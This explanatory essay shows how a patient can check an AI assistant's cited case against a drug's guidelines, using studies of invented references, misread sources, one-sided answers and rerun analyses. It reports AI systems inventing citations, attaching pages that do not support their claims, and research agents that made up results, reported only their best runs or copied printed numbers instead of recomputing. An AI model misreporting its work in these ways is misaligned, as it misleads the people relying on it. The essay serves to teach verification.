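| References in PubMed Central, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.27% |
| References on SSRN, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.91% |
| Links from ten systems with web search (Rao and colleagues) | 3% to 13% |
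| References that ten models gave on request (Naser) | 11% to 57% |
| References that 13 models gave on request (Xu and colleagues) | 14% to 95% |

The rates for models are hundreds or thousands of times higher than some of the rates for papers, but the two are compatible. Most references in published papers never came from a chatbot, and authors may have noticed and removed false ones that did. The tests also ask models for long lists from memory, which is a hard task. If one reference in 100 came straight from a chatbot, 40% of those were invented, and authors caught half of the inventions, then 0.2% of published references would be invented, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central.

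Authors and reviewers don't catch every fake reference. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 39 of them admitted to copying reference entries into their papers without checking. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so actual habits may be worse. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints through to publication and found that 85% of the unmatched references were still there. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit by the time it ended.

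The patient can therefore learn little about the assistant's case from the rates for published papers, because no author has checked its 30 references. If the assistant can search the web, the tests by Rao and colleagues are the closest comparison. At their lowest rate, 3%, a case with 30 references would have a 60% chance of containing at least one invented reference if the errors were independent. All three models that they compared by subject did poorly in medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst, with 17% of its healthcare links failing to open, though some of those were dead rather than invented.

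### Two government documents

In May 2025 a presidential commission chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 references were to studies that did not exist. One named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as the first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, and she told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting, which could explain a garbled reference but not a reference to a paper that its supposed author had never heard of. The government replaced the seven references within a day.

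*The Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the MAHA report contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to its citations. This is strong evidence that somebody used an OpenAI tool to gather at least some of the references. It doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the report's text or produced all seven invented references.

The second document comes from Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS). In June 2026, HHS announced new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Among other things, the programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred HHS from applying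 the policy while the case continues.

Cooper remarked that some of the studies HHS had cited on body literacy seemed not to exist or not to support what it cited them for. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration the plaintiffs filed, five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Of those five, two seemed to be completely made up, and three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Those three look more like garbled references than invented works, and a careless person could have produced them without a chatbot.

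Cooper did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. The department did not immediately respond when Education Week (2026) asked for comment on the ruling. So the evidence of AI use is weaker here than for the MAHA report, where the software left a trace.

News coverage can make the references seem more important to the outcome than they were. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) summarises the decision as a ruling that officials had backed the new requirements with studies that appear not to exist. In the 61-page opinion, the references take up one sentence and a supporting quotation. Cooper also thought the conditions were probably too vague to follow, and HHS had written of a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. He thought, too, that HHS had ignored evidence against teaching only abstinence and hadn't explained why it was changing course.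 These are preliminary conclusions, and HHS had barely argued the merits. But if all seven articles had been real and accurately cited, most of Cooper's objections would have remained.

### What one invented reference implies

If the patient looks up the article on kidney damage and finds that it doesn't exist, she might reason that each claim should be judged on its own evidence. The claim about kidneys has lost its support, but the report of the largest trial still exists, and the false citation doesn't change the number of deaths in it. Even the claim about kidneys could be true. A doctor can remember a finding correctly and name the wrong journal, and a language model may have learned a fair picture of the research without retaining its sources.

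Or she might reason that the invented article shows how the assistant works. It can't have learned the claim from an article that doesn't exist, so it must have written the claim first and added the reference afterwards. If it did that once, it may have done it throughout, and even the real references could have played no part in producing its claims.

Evidence from research papers is mixed on whether one invented reference is a reason to doubt the rest of a paper. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that one invented reference needn't mean the others are false. But the Lancet audit found an article in which 18 of 30 references were fake. And on arXiv, a large preprint site, invented references were 4.5 times as common in papers that moderators rejected as in papers they accepted. The moderators don't routinely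 check reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other faults in the same papers. People submitted all of these papers under their own names, and the pattern may be different when an AI system makes the case.

The patient can estimate how much less to trust the case. A case is *built from sources* if the assistant found the evidence first and wrote its claims to fit. Before checking anything, she puts the odds that this case was built from sources at 4 to 1, or 80%. She then checks one reference at random and finds that it is invented. Suppose 3% of references are invented in cases built from sources, and 60% in other cases. An invented reference is therefore 20 times more likely if the case was not built from sources, so she has to divide her odds by 20, which brings them to 1 to 5, or about 17%.

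4/1 × 1/20 = 1/5

Odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of one in six, or about 17%. In a thousand such checks, 800 would involve cases built from sources and would turn up 24 invented references. The other 200 would turn up 120. So 24 of the 144 invented references, or one in six, would come from cases built from sources.

The numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on the factor of 20, and also on her stopping after one reference. On the same assumptions, a reference is about 2.4 times as likely to exist in a case built from sources (97% compared with 40%), so each one she finds raises her odds. Two more references that exist would bring the probability back to about 54%. If she looked up all 30 and only the one on kidneys was missing, she could be almost certain that the assistant had worked from sources. One invented reference in 30 is no more than she should expect, given the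 tests with web search.

That recovery is too large, for two reasons. Invented references tend to cluster, so the references aren't independent evidence. And an assistant with web search can write a claim first and then find a real article with a suitable title, so a reference that exists is weaker evidence of honest work than the calculation assumes.

Both views can guide her, because they apply to different parts of the case. Where she has read the source and it supports the claim, the invented article elsewhere doesn't weaken that claim. She should put less trust in the parts she has taken on the assistant's word. These include the references she hasn't looked up, so checking only a sample is riskier. They also include judgements with no reference, such as the assistant's view that the largest trial outweighs the earlier ones.

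She can also tell the assistant that the article doesn't exist. It may apologise and offer another, much as the government replaced the references in the MAHA report. If the new article is real but the sentence about kidneys hasn't changed, the sentence didn't come from either article. She should treat the replacement as a new citation and read it before giving the claim any credit.

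## Real sources that do not say what is claimed

The patient has found the largest trial's report in PubMed, so she knows it exists. She still has to check whether the assistant described its contents accurately. The second premise of the argument for tracing, that a non-expert can check each claim, is much harder to satisfy here because she has to read medical papers, not just look them up.

### What counts as support

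A source supports a claim only if it states or implies the whole claim. "Implies" covers small steps, such as working out a percentage from two numbers in a table, but not steps that need evidence from elsewhere. If the trial report gives equal deaths after one year and the assistant wrote "two years", the report doesn't support the claim, even though most of the words match.

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. An early trial report might support the claim that D halves deaths even if every later trial contradicted it. A true claim can also come with a citation that has nothing to do with it. When the patient compares a claim with its source, she learns only whether the assistant reported the source correctly.

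A source can also be on the right topic without supporting the claim. For example, an article about the right dose of D for people with kidney disease can mention D and kidneys in every paragraph and still contain nothing about whether D damages kidneys.

Finally, a source can support a claim that the model would have made without it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on models that answer from supplied documents, gives the example of a model that can name Germany's capital without them. It can answer "Berlin" and then cite any document that supports the answer. The citation is correct, but the paper calls it *faithful* only if the answer depended on the document.

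In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be made to cite a passage that doesn't support its answer. They gave a small language model a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. It then gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, to which the words "Heath Ledger plays the" had been added at the end, even though the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

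Citations moved in this way for 14%, 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search for correct answers did no better. All four models were far smaller than the assistants most people use, so these rates may not apply to the patient's assistant.

She couldn't run this experiment on her assistant, because it requires control over what the model reads. She doesn't need to, because whether the trial report supports the claim about deaths doesn't depend on how the assistant came to cite it. Reliance matters only when she wants to know whether the assistant built its case from sources.

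### Scoring a passage

Researchers commonly score citations with two measures, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to a 2023 benchmark called ALCE. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of claims supported by the sources cited for them.

| Claim | Cited source | Support? |
|---|---|---|
| In the largest trial, as many patients had died after two years on D as on placebo | Report of the trial | Yes |
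| | Registry entry with the trial's results | Yes |
| Earlier trials found fewer deaths on D than on placebo | Review of the earlier trials | Yes |
| | Survey of how often doctors prescribe D | No |
| D may damage the kidneys | Guide to dosing D in kidney disease | No |
| Kidney damage would explain why the largest trial found no benefit | None | No |

Precision = supporting citations / all citations = 3/5 = 60%

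Recall = supported claims / all claims = 2/4 = 50%

If the assistant deleted the survey and the dosing guide, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 50%. Recall is therefore more useful to the patient, because she would have to take every unsupported claim on trust.

Recall also depends on which claims need a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out sentences that don't need one. If the last claim counts as the assistant's own inference and is left out, recall rises to two out of three, or 67%, even though the patient would know no more about her kidneys.

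### Six misreadings

The dosing guide is an easy case because it contains nothing about the claim. A misreading is harder to spot when the source contains something close to the claim.

| Misreading | What the paper contains | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | D did not reduce deaths in patients over 70 | D does not reduce deaths in adults |
| Correlation reported as cause | Patients on D had more kidney disease than other patients | D causes kidney disease |
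| Hypothesis cited as a finding | A suggestion that D might harm the kidneys, with a call for a study | Researchers found that D harms the kidneys |
| Dropped qualification | Deaths were equal, but a third of the patients had stopped taking D | Deaths were equal |
| Reversed result | Fewer patients died on D | More patients died on D |
| Abstract that outruns its paper | An abstract that calls D unsafe for the kidneys, and results in which one blood test changed slightly | D is unsafe for the kidneys |

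The patient can catch a reversed result by finding the sentence in the paper that states it. A hypothesis usually appears near the end of a paper, with words like "might". To catch the error about kidney disease, she has to know that doctors may prescribe D to people who are already sicker. She can check whether the researchers assigned patients to D at random, which would make that explanation unlikely.

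When an abstract claims more than its paper supports, readers may not be able to tell if the journal charges for the full text. Samsonau (2026) points out in *sciwrite-lint* that a model, too, may have seen only the abstract or even just the title of a paper, and may fill in plausible details without telling the user.

AI summaries often drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The paper counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of the participants, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. For example, "Patients on D did not live longer" becomes broad if a model rewrites it as "D does not help patients live longer".

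Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts, 65 did, and the number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. So the patient can't fix the problem by asking her assistant to be accurate. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Summaries by the three Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The study included no models from after March 2025.

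Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Sometimes they are, because doctors have to apply trial results to patients who were not in the trial. But the assistant's conclusion, "D does not reduce deaths", is also a broad statement in the present tense, so the patient should find the step where the assistant moved from the trial's participants to everyone who takes D.

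### Working links, relevant pages, missing facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the pages that AI systems cite support the claims they are cited for. The researchers, at the consulting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, then had an AI judge decide whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for seven of the models.

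| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks on a link and skims the page will therefore usually feel reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the fact. Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but the judge compared each claim only with the cited page, so a true claim with the wrong page attached would fail.

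Newer models did not reliably do better. Support fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, though it rose from 52% to 59% between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

The figures are rough. The judge failed any citation it was uncertain about. When it assessed relevance, it was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the same limit applied when it assessed support, it would have missed evidence further down. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the rates at which models produced usable reports are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model. Differences of a few points between models probably mean little.

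The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, longer searches might lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, the patient shouldn't take a long search as a sign of careful reading.

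Hirsch and colleagues looked inside three open-source research systems and found evidence for the suspicion about combining sources. In these systems, some AI agents summarise web pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an *orchestrator* agent assembles the report. The researchers compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received.

Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the agent that wrote notes did so in 71%. Some of these mistakes never reached the final report. Of those that did, 85% began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing source. An AI model did this grading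 too, and it agreed with human graders on 76% of 50 sentences.

If the patient can't find the equal numbers of deaths in the trial report, she should give the assistant only that report and ask it to quote the passage, rather than ask it to search again. She can then look for the passage in the report herself.

### Answers that take the side of the question

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine AI search and research products as they stood on 27 August 2025. The products have changed since then, but the audit checked whether answers present both sides, which Onweller and colleagues did not. Of its 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on disputed issues, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

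An AI judge compared each statement with each listed source and marked the pairs in which the source supported the statement, whether or not the answer cited it there. *Citation accuracy* is the same as citation precision. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of those supporting pairs that the answer cites. In the passage about D, suppose the review of earlier trials also reports kidney damage. The assistant would then have cited three of four supporting pairs, so thoroughness would be 75%. Recall would still be 50%, because the assistant cited the dosing guide for kidney damage instead of the review.

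| System | One-sided answers | Statements no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
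| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |

The other three products, ordinary AI search engines from You.com, Bing and Perplexity, had citation accuracy of 40% to 68%. For You.com and Perplexity, the listed sources did not support 23% to 47% of relevant statements.

Perplexity's 58% citation accuracy is hard to reconcile with the finding that its sources supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements, unless most of the accurate citations accompanied statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than in its table. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-5 Deep Research used its sources much better than the rest, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

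Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count an answer as one-sided if it lacks either statements for or statements against the position in the question. Even the most balanced research system gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. For example, GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban on bottled water when they asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when they asked why we should not.

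This happens partly because the questions are leading. "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" presupposes that it can't, and a person might go along with that too. But patients also ask leading questions. If she typed "Why doesn't D work?", the dissenting case may come more from her wording than from the evidence. She can open a new conversation and ask why D does work. If the assistant argues that equally well, its dissent gives her little reason to doubt the guidelines.

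An answer can sound cautious and still be one-sided. Copilot gave the most one-sided answers, but none of them used the most confident language. Checking the citations would not reveal the problem either, because they can all be sound in a one-sided answer.

### Human authors misquote too

Some of these failures are much older than AI. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature against their sources. Here a "quotation" is any statement attributed to a source, including a paraphrase. The paper estimates that 17% of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8% contain a major error, meaning the source doesn't support the statement at all.

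In one major error, a paper claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited a source that never mentioned the condition. In a typical minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put it at 25%. The later figure is lower because the researchers changed how they count quotations, and the older studies also give 17% with the new method.

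Onweller and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models look worse than human writers, since 23% to 61% of their citations failed. The human and model figures come from different kinds of text and different standards, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the human figures do show that the patient should not make much of a single misread citation. With an 8% rate of major errors, an article with 30 citations would contain 2.4 major errors on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%.

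1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 0.92

One misread citation is a weaker sign of a bad case than one invented reference, because competent researchers often misread sources. A misreading still defeats any claim that depends on it, even one essential to the case. The patient can also check whether the errors favour one side. Suppose she finds five misreadings and all five make D look worse. If careless mistakes were equally likely to favour D or count against it, all five would count against it only once in 32 times.

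Some authors misquote papers because they haven't read them. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints in references to famous papers, including one with 4,300 citations. There are thousands of ways to mistype a volume, page and year, so when the same misprint appears in many reference lists, the citing authors probably copied it from one another. From the share of repeated misprints, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. But someone could read a paper and still copy the reference to save typing, and the two researchers acknowledge a lively debate over this point in *An introduction to the theory of citing*.

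Copying can also spread errors of content. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes seven papers that quoted the philosopher Ortega y Gasset and cited a work by Cole and Cole that had distorted the same quotation. Six of the seven reproduced every distortion. The sample is small, but it's hard to see how six authors could have made the same mistakes if they had gone back to Ortega.

In a 2009 *BMJ* study, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how citations had turned a weak claim into accepted fact. The claim was that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were a finding, and later papers cited those papers. *Micropublications*, which proposes a format for linking claims to their evidence, draws on Greenberg's work to argue that such distortion remains common.

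The same thing could happen with D. Suppose one paper suggests that D might harm the kidneys, a review cites it as having found harm, and the assistant cites the review. The patient opens the review and finds a sentence that supports the assistant's claim word for word. She would discover the problem only by following the review's citation to the first paper. Finding support in a review is only part of the check, and for an essential claim she has to continue to the primary evidence.

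### What the cited scientists noticed

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* warns that doctors and the general public are less likely than specialists to notice misleading citations. A dispute over climate science shows which misleading citations nonspecialists are likely to miss.

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a 140-page report by five authors who dispute the mainstream view of how much harm climate change does. The news site Carbon Brief ran samples of the text through AI detectors, which gave a very low probability that AI had written it, so people appear to have written the report. Carbon Brief then contacted the researchers who wrote most of the roughly 240 peer-reviewed papers the report cites and asked whether it had used their work to make false or misleading statements. *Factcheck*, by Tandon, Hickman and colleagues, lists more than 100 such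 statements, some of them identified by other experts.

A lay reader could have caught some of these. The report cites a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues for the statement that the greening of the planet by plants continues "with no evidence of slowdown". According to the paper's abstract, drought has slowed the greening. The title states that greening continues despite drought, which would mislead anyone who read no further. The report also suggests that poor countries are as likely as rich ones to benefit from carbon dioxide emissions. The only reference in that paragraph is a 2024 paper by the economist Richard Tol, who objected that it concludes the opposite.

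A lay reader who checks only the numbers would probably miss other misreadings. The report cites a 2020 paper by Haverd and colleagues, which found that rising carbon dioxide had increased global photosynthesis by 30% since 1900, compared with the 17% that models predicted. The report infers that economic models may have understated the benefits to crops. Delphine Deryng, a lead author for the UN's climate panel, replied that the paper studied natural ecosystems, not crops.

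The report also gives the acidity of "the ocean" during the last ice age, based on work by James Rae of the University of St Andrews. Rae pointed out that his measurements came only from the deep Southern Ocean. Coral reefs and major fisheries are near the surface, where the water was less acidic than it is today. A lay reader could find the words "deep Southern Ocean" in his abstract, but she would also have to know that deep and surface water can differ in acidity.

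The last kind of problem is a citation that supports the claim but may still lead the reader to the wrong conclusion. Comparing the claim with the source won't reveal it. The marine ecologist Jeff Clements had reviewed studies of ocean acidification and found little effect on fish behaviour. He agreed that the report cited him accurately "from an explicit textual perspective", but objected that other species and biological processes are vulnerable and that his result doesn't mean acidification is harmless.

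Carbon Brief asked scientists to point out faults, and pages without comments may be pages that nobody checked, so its count isn't an error rate. Some of the comments are also disputes between specialists. One scientist objected that a cited paper on a volcanic eruption had ignored the effect of airborne particles, and its author, Stuart Jenkins, replied that he had considered the effect and judged it small.

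Most of the scientists who replied presumably share the consensus that the report attacks, so when the patient asks them what their papers mean, she is deferring to experts again unless she can check their answers. She can check some of them, for example by reading a sentence that a scientist points to in the abstract. But when a scientist objects that an accurate citation gives the wrong impression, as Clements did, she is relying on his judgement and should record it as an expert opinion.

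The patient can use Carbon Brief's method on a smaller scale. Journal articles usually give an author's email address. For each essential claim, she can send that author the assistant's sentence and ask whether the paper supports it and, if not, which passage shows the mistake.

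## Data, calculations and proofs that can be rerun

The assistant ran four of the analyses in its case itself, so the patient has no article to compare them with. Based on one of them, it claims that all the trials of D combined show no difference in deaths. It has given her this result and the *code*, the instructions a computer followed to get it. She can ask four questions about them.

1. Does the code run?
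2. Does it give the number that the assistant reported?
3. Does the number survive other reasonable choices, such as which trials to include?
4. Does it measure what the argument needs?

The patient can answer the first two questions by rerunning the analysis. She needs no medical training for this, though she may want help from someone who programs. She can partly answer the third by changing a choice and seeing how the result changes, but telling a reasonable choice from a silly one takes knowledge of the field. For the fourth, she can check whether the analysis and the conclusion concern the same patients, the same kind of deaths and the same length of time, but she needs a specialist for anything beyond that.

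### Rerunning the analysis of drug D

The patient should get the data from the trial registry or the published trial reports, even if the assistant offers her a file. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes tests of two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which made up results when experiments went badly. If the assistant made up its data, a rerun on the same file would reproduce the false result. Here she needs only two numbers from each trial, the deaths on D and the deaths on placebo, and she can compare them with the assistant's file line by line.

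Next she asks which versions of the software the assistant used and installs them. Updates sometimes change how a program handles missing values or rounding, so with a different version she couldn't tell whether a new answer came from the data or the software.

Before running the code, she deletes any results saved with it. A script can recreate a table by reading saved numbers without repeating the calculation, as *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) points out. Asking a second AI system to do the rerun carries a similar risk. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in a paper when missing materials had kept them from reproducing the result. As a simple precaution, she can also change one death count in the data to an absurd value. If the answer stays the same,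 the code isn't calculating it from the data.

Suppose the code runs and gives a *risk ratio* of 0.98, as the assistant reported. The risk ratio is the risk of dying on D divided by the risk on placebo, so 1 would mean no difference.

(246 / 2,500) ÷ (250 / 2,500) = 0.98

The patient also notices that the code excludes trials shorter than two years. That rule removes three of the five trials, although the assistant's claim was about "all the trials". She restores the original data and changes one choice at a time, going back to the assistant's version before each new change. The results below are invented.

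| What she changes | Trials | Deaths on D | Deaths on placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 246 | 250 | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Count only deaths from the disease that D treats | 2 | 118 | 121 | 0.98 (0.76 to 1.25) |
| Ignore deaths in the first month | 2 | 231 | 233 | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18) |
| Include trials that lasted at least one year | 5 | 396 | 460 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.98) |

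The interval shows roughly which ratios are compatible with the data. In the first three rows it includes 1, so the trials don't clearly show that D changes the risk of death. In the last row, 14% fewer patients died on D, and the interval excludes 1. Rerunning the calculation reproduced the assistant's number exactly, but changing one exclusion rule made the finding disappear.

This doesn't show that D works. Short trials can miss later deaths, so there is a good reason to leave them out, but long trials tend to lose track of more patients. A specialist would have to judge which rule is better. But the patient now knows the claim depends on a choice the assistant didn't mention, and she can ask it to defend that choice.

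She can also make some progress on the fourth question. The largest trial supplied 2,000 of the 2,500 patients in each group of the assistant's analysis, and it enrolled only people over 70. If she is 50, the analysis mostly measures what D does for people much older than she is.

She should ask how many versions of the analysis the assistant ran before settling on this one. The agents in the NDTV story also repeated an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Rerunning the analysis can't reveal this, because the reported version is genuine and gives the same number every time. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that 114 of the 135 AI-written papers in a study had integrity defects, and concludes that checks of the final manuscript have limits. Records of the work would help, such as the ledger described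 in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), in which AI agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. For the patient, the ledger would have to include the runs that the assistant chose not to report.

A stricter test is to have someone write the analysis again from its description, without seeing the code. If the new program gives a different answer, one of the two programs has a mistake or the description is incomplete. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that attempts this test on social science papers.

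### A spreadsheet error and two disputed choices

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, was the subject of a well-known reanalysis in economics. The paper examined 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. It reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of yearly output, and grew by about 3% or more at lower levels of debt. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper in support of spending cuts, but its finding was never an expert consensus, and other economists had questioned it before the reanalysis.

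Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures from public data and couldn't. They then sent him their working spreadsheet. In 2013, he and his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a reanalysis in which average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%.

A formula in the spreadsheet that should have averaged 20 rows stopped after 15, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Anyone who can open a spreadsheet can see the error, and Reinhart and Rogoff promptly admitted it. It became the most famous part of the story, but it lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points.

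Two choices accounted for most of the gap. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early years of high debt in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They had also given each country equal weight, however many years it spent in the high-debt group. In the corrected data, either choice alone lowers average growth from 2.2% to about 1.9%. Together they lower it to about 0.3%, because the exclusions left New Zealand with a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and equal weighting made that year count as much as 19 years of moderate growth in Britain.

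Reinhart and Rogoff defended both choices. They said the early data for New Zealand were new to their collection and they hadn't yet checked them. They argued that equal weighting prevents a few countries with long spells of high debt from dominating the average. An economist can judge these reasons, but a lay reader can't do so from the spreadsheet.

The fourth question remained open too. Even in the reanalysis, growth was slower when debt was above 90% of output than when it was below. The politicians' argument depended on debt slowing growth, but slow growth also raises debt relative to output, and a table of averages can't separate the two effects.

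Changing one choice at a time, as the patient did, would have shown two small effects here and missed the large one. Trying every combination is more thorough. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes an astronomy study in which researchers did this. They chose 12 versions of an analysis in advance, combining different ways of selecting objects, masking parts of the sky and correcting the measured positions. The same data gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The published value was about 2.70, and only one version matched it.

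The correction needed for a match was printed in the original paper, but the AI agents didn't recognise that it mattered until the analysis showed its effect. A match also doesn't prove that somebody has recovered the original reasoning, since one of several acceptable methods may give the right number by luck. The patient can't run every combination of choices if she doesn't know which choices exist, but she can ask the assistant to list them and ask a different assistant what the first one left out.

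### What a failed rerun shows

A case against the consensus may also rely on a rerun that didn't reproduce the original result. Suppose the assistant claims it repeated the analysis behind the drug guidelines and got a different answer. The patient needs to know how often such a mismatch means the original was wrong.

In July 2026 the American company SAI Labs used AI agents to try to reproduce all 168 papers accepted for oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), about 0.7% of submissions. The agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded its code and data, ran the experiments where they could and compared the results with those in the paper.

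The press accounts give the same counts of papers but disagree on one of the thresholds. According to Qazinform, 92 papers had at least five testable claims, and the agents reproduced "more than two of those claims" in only 34. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) also gives 92 papers but sets the threshold at more than 40% of the claims. Both versions require three successes for a paper with five claims, but for a paper with 20, the first still requires three and the second requires nine. The percentage is more plausible, since both accounts give the next threshold as 80%, which only eight papers passed. Perhaps an earlier account had "more than two in five" and somebody shortened it.

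机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) also uses 40%, but its denominator for the 34 and the eight papers is 105 complete reproductions instead of 92. It reports a median score of 28% to 30%, whether the audit required at least one, three or five testable claims per paper, so a typical paper had fewer than a third of its claims reproduced.

程 also writes that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced, which is 92 minus 34. The 58 would include a paper in which the agents had confirmed two of five claims.

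Some of the failures suggest that a paper was wrong. The main advantage claimed for one paper's method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. In other cases the authors had left out a file, or an update had broken software that the code needed. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments. A missing file is a good reason not to trust a result, but it doesn't show that the result is false.

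A rerun can also fail because of whoever does it. *RECLAIM* (2026) gave several AI agents the same 100 machine learning papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27, Qwen3.6-27B reproduced 13 and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced 10. The differences must have come from the agents, which used only 10% to 26% of their available computing time. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger exercise, in which independent teams, all using AI agents, reached conflicting results on 242 papers. According to Dong and colleagues, the organisers withdrew one finding that a paper was wrong, because the rerun had compared running times in different units.

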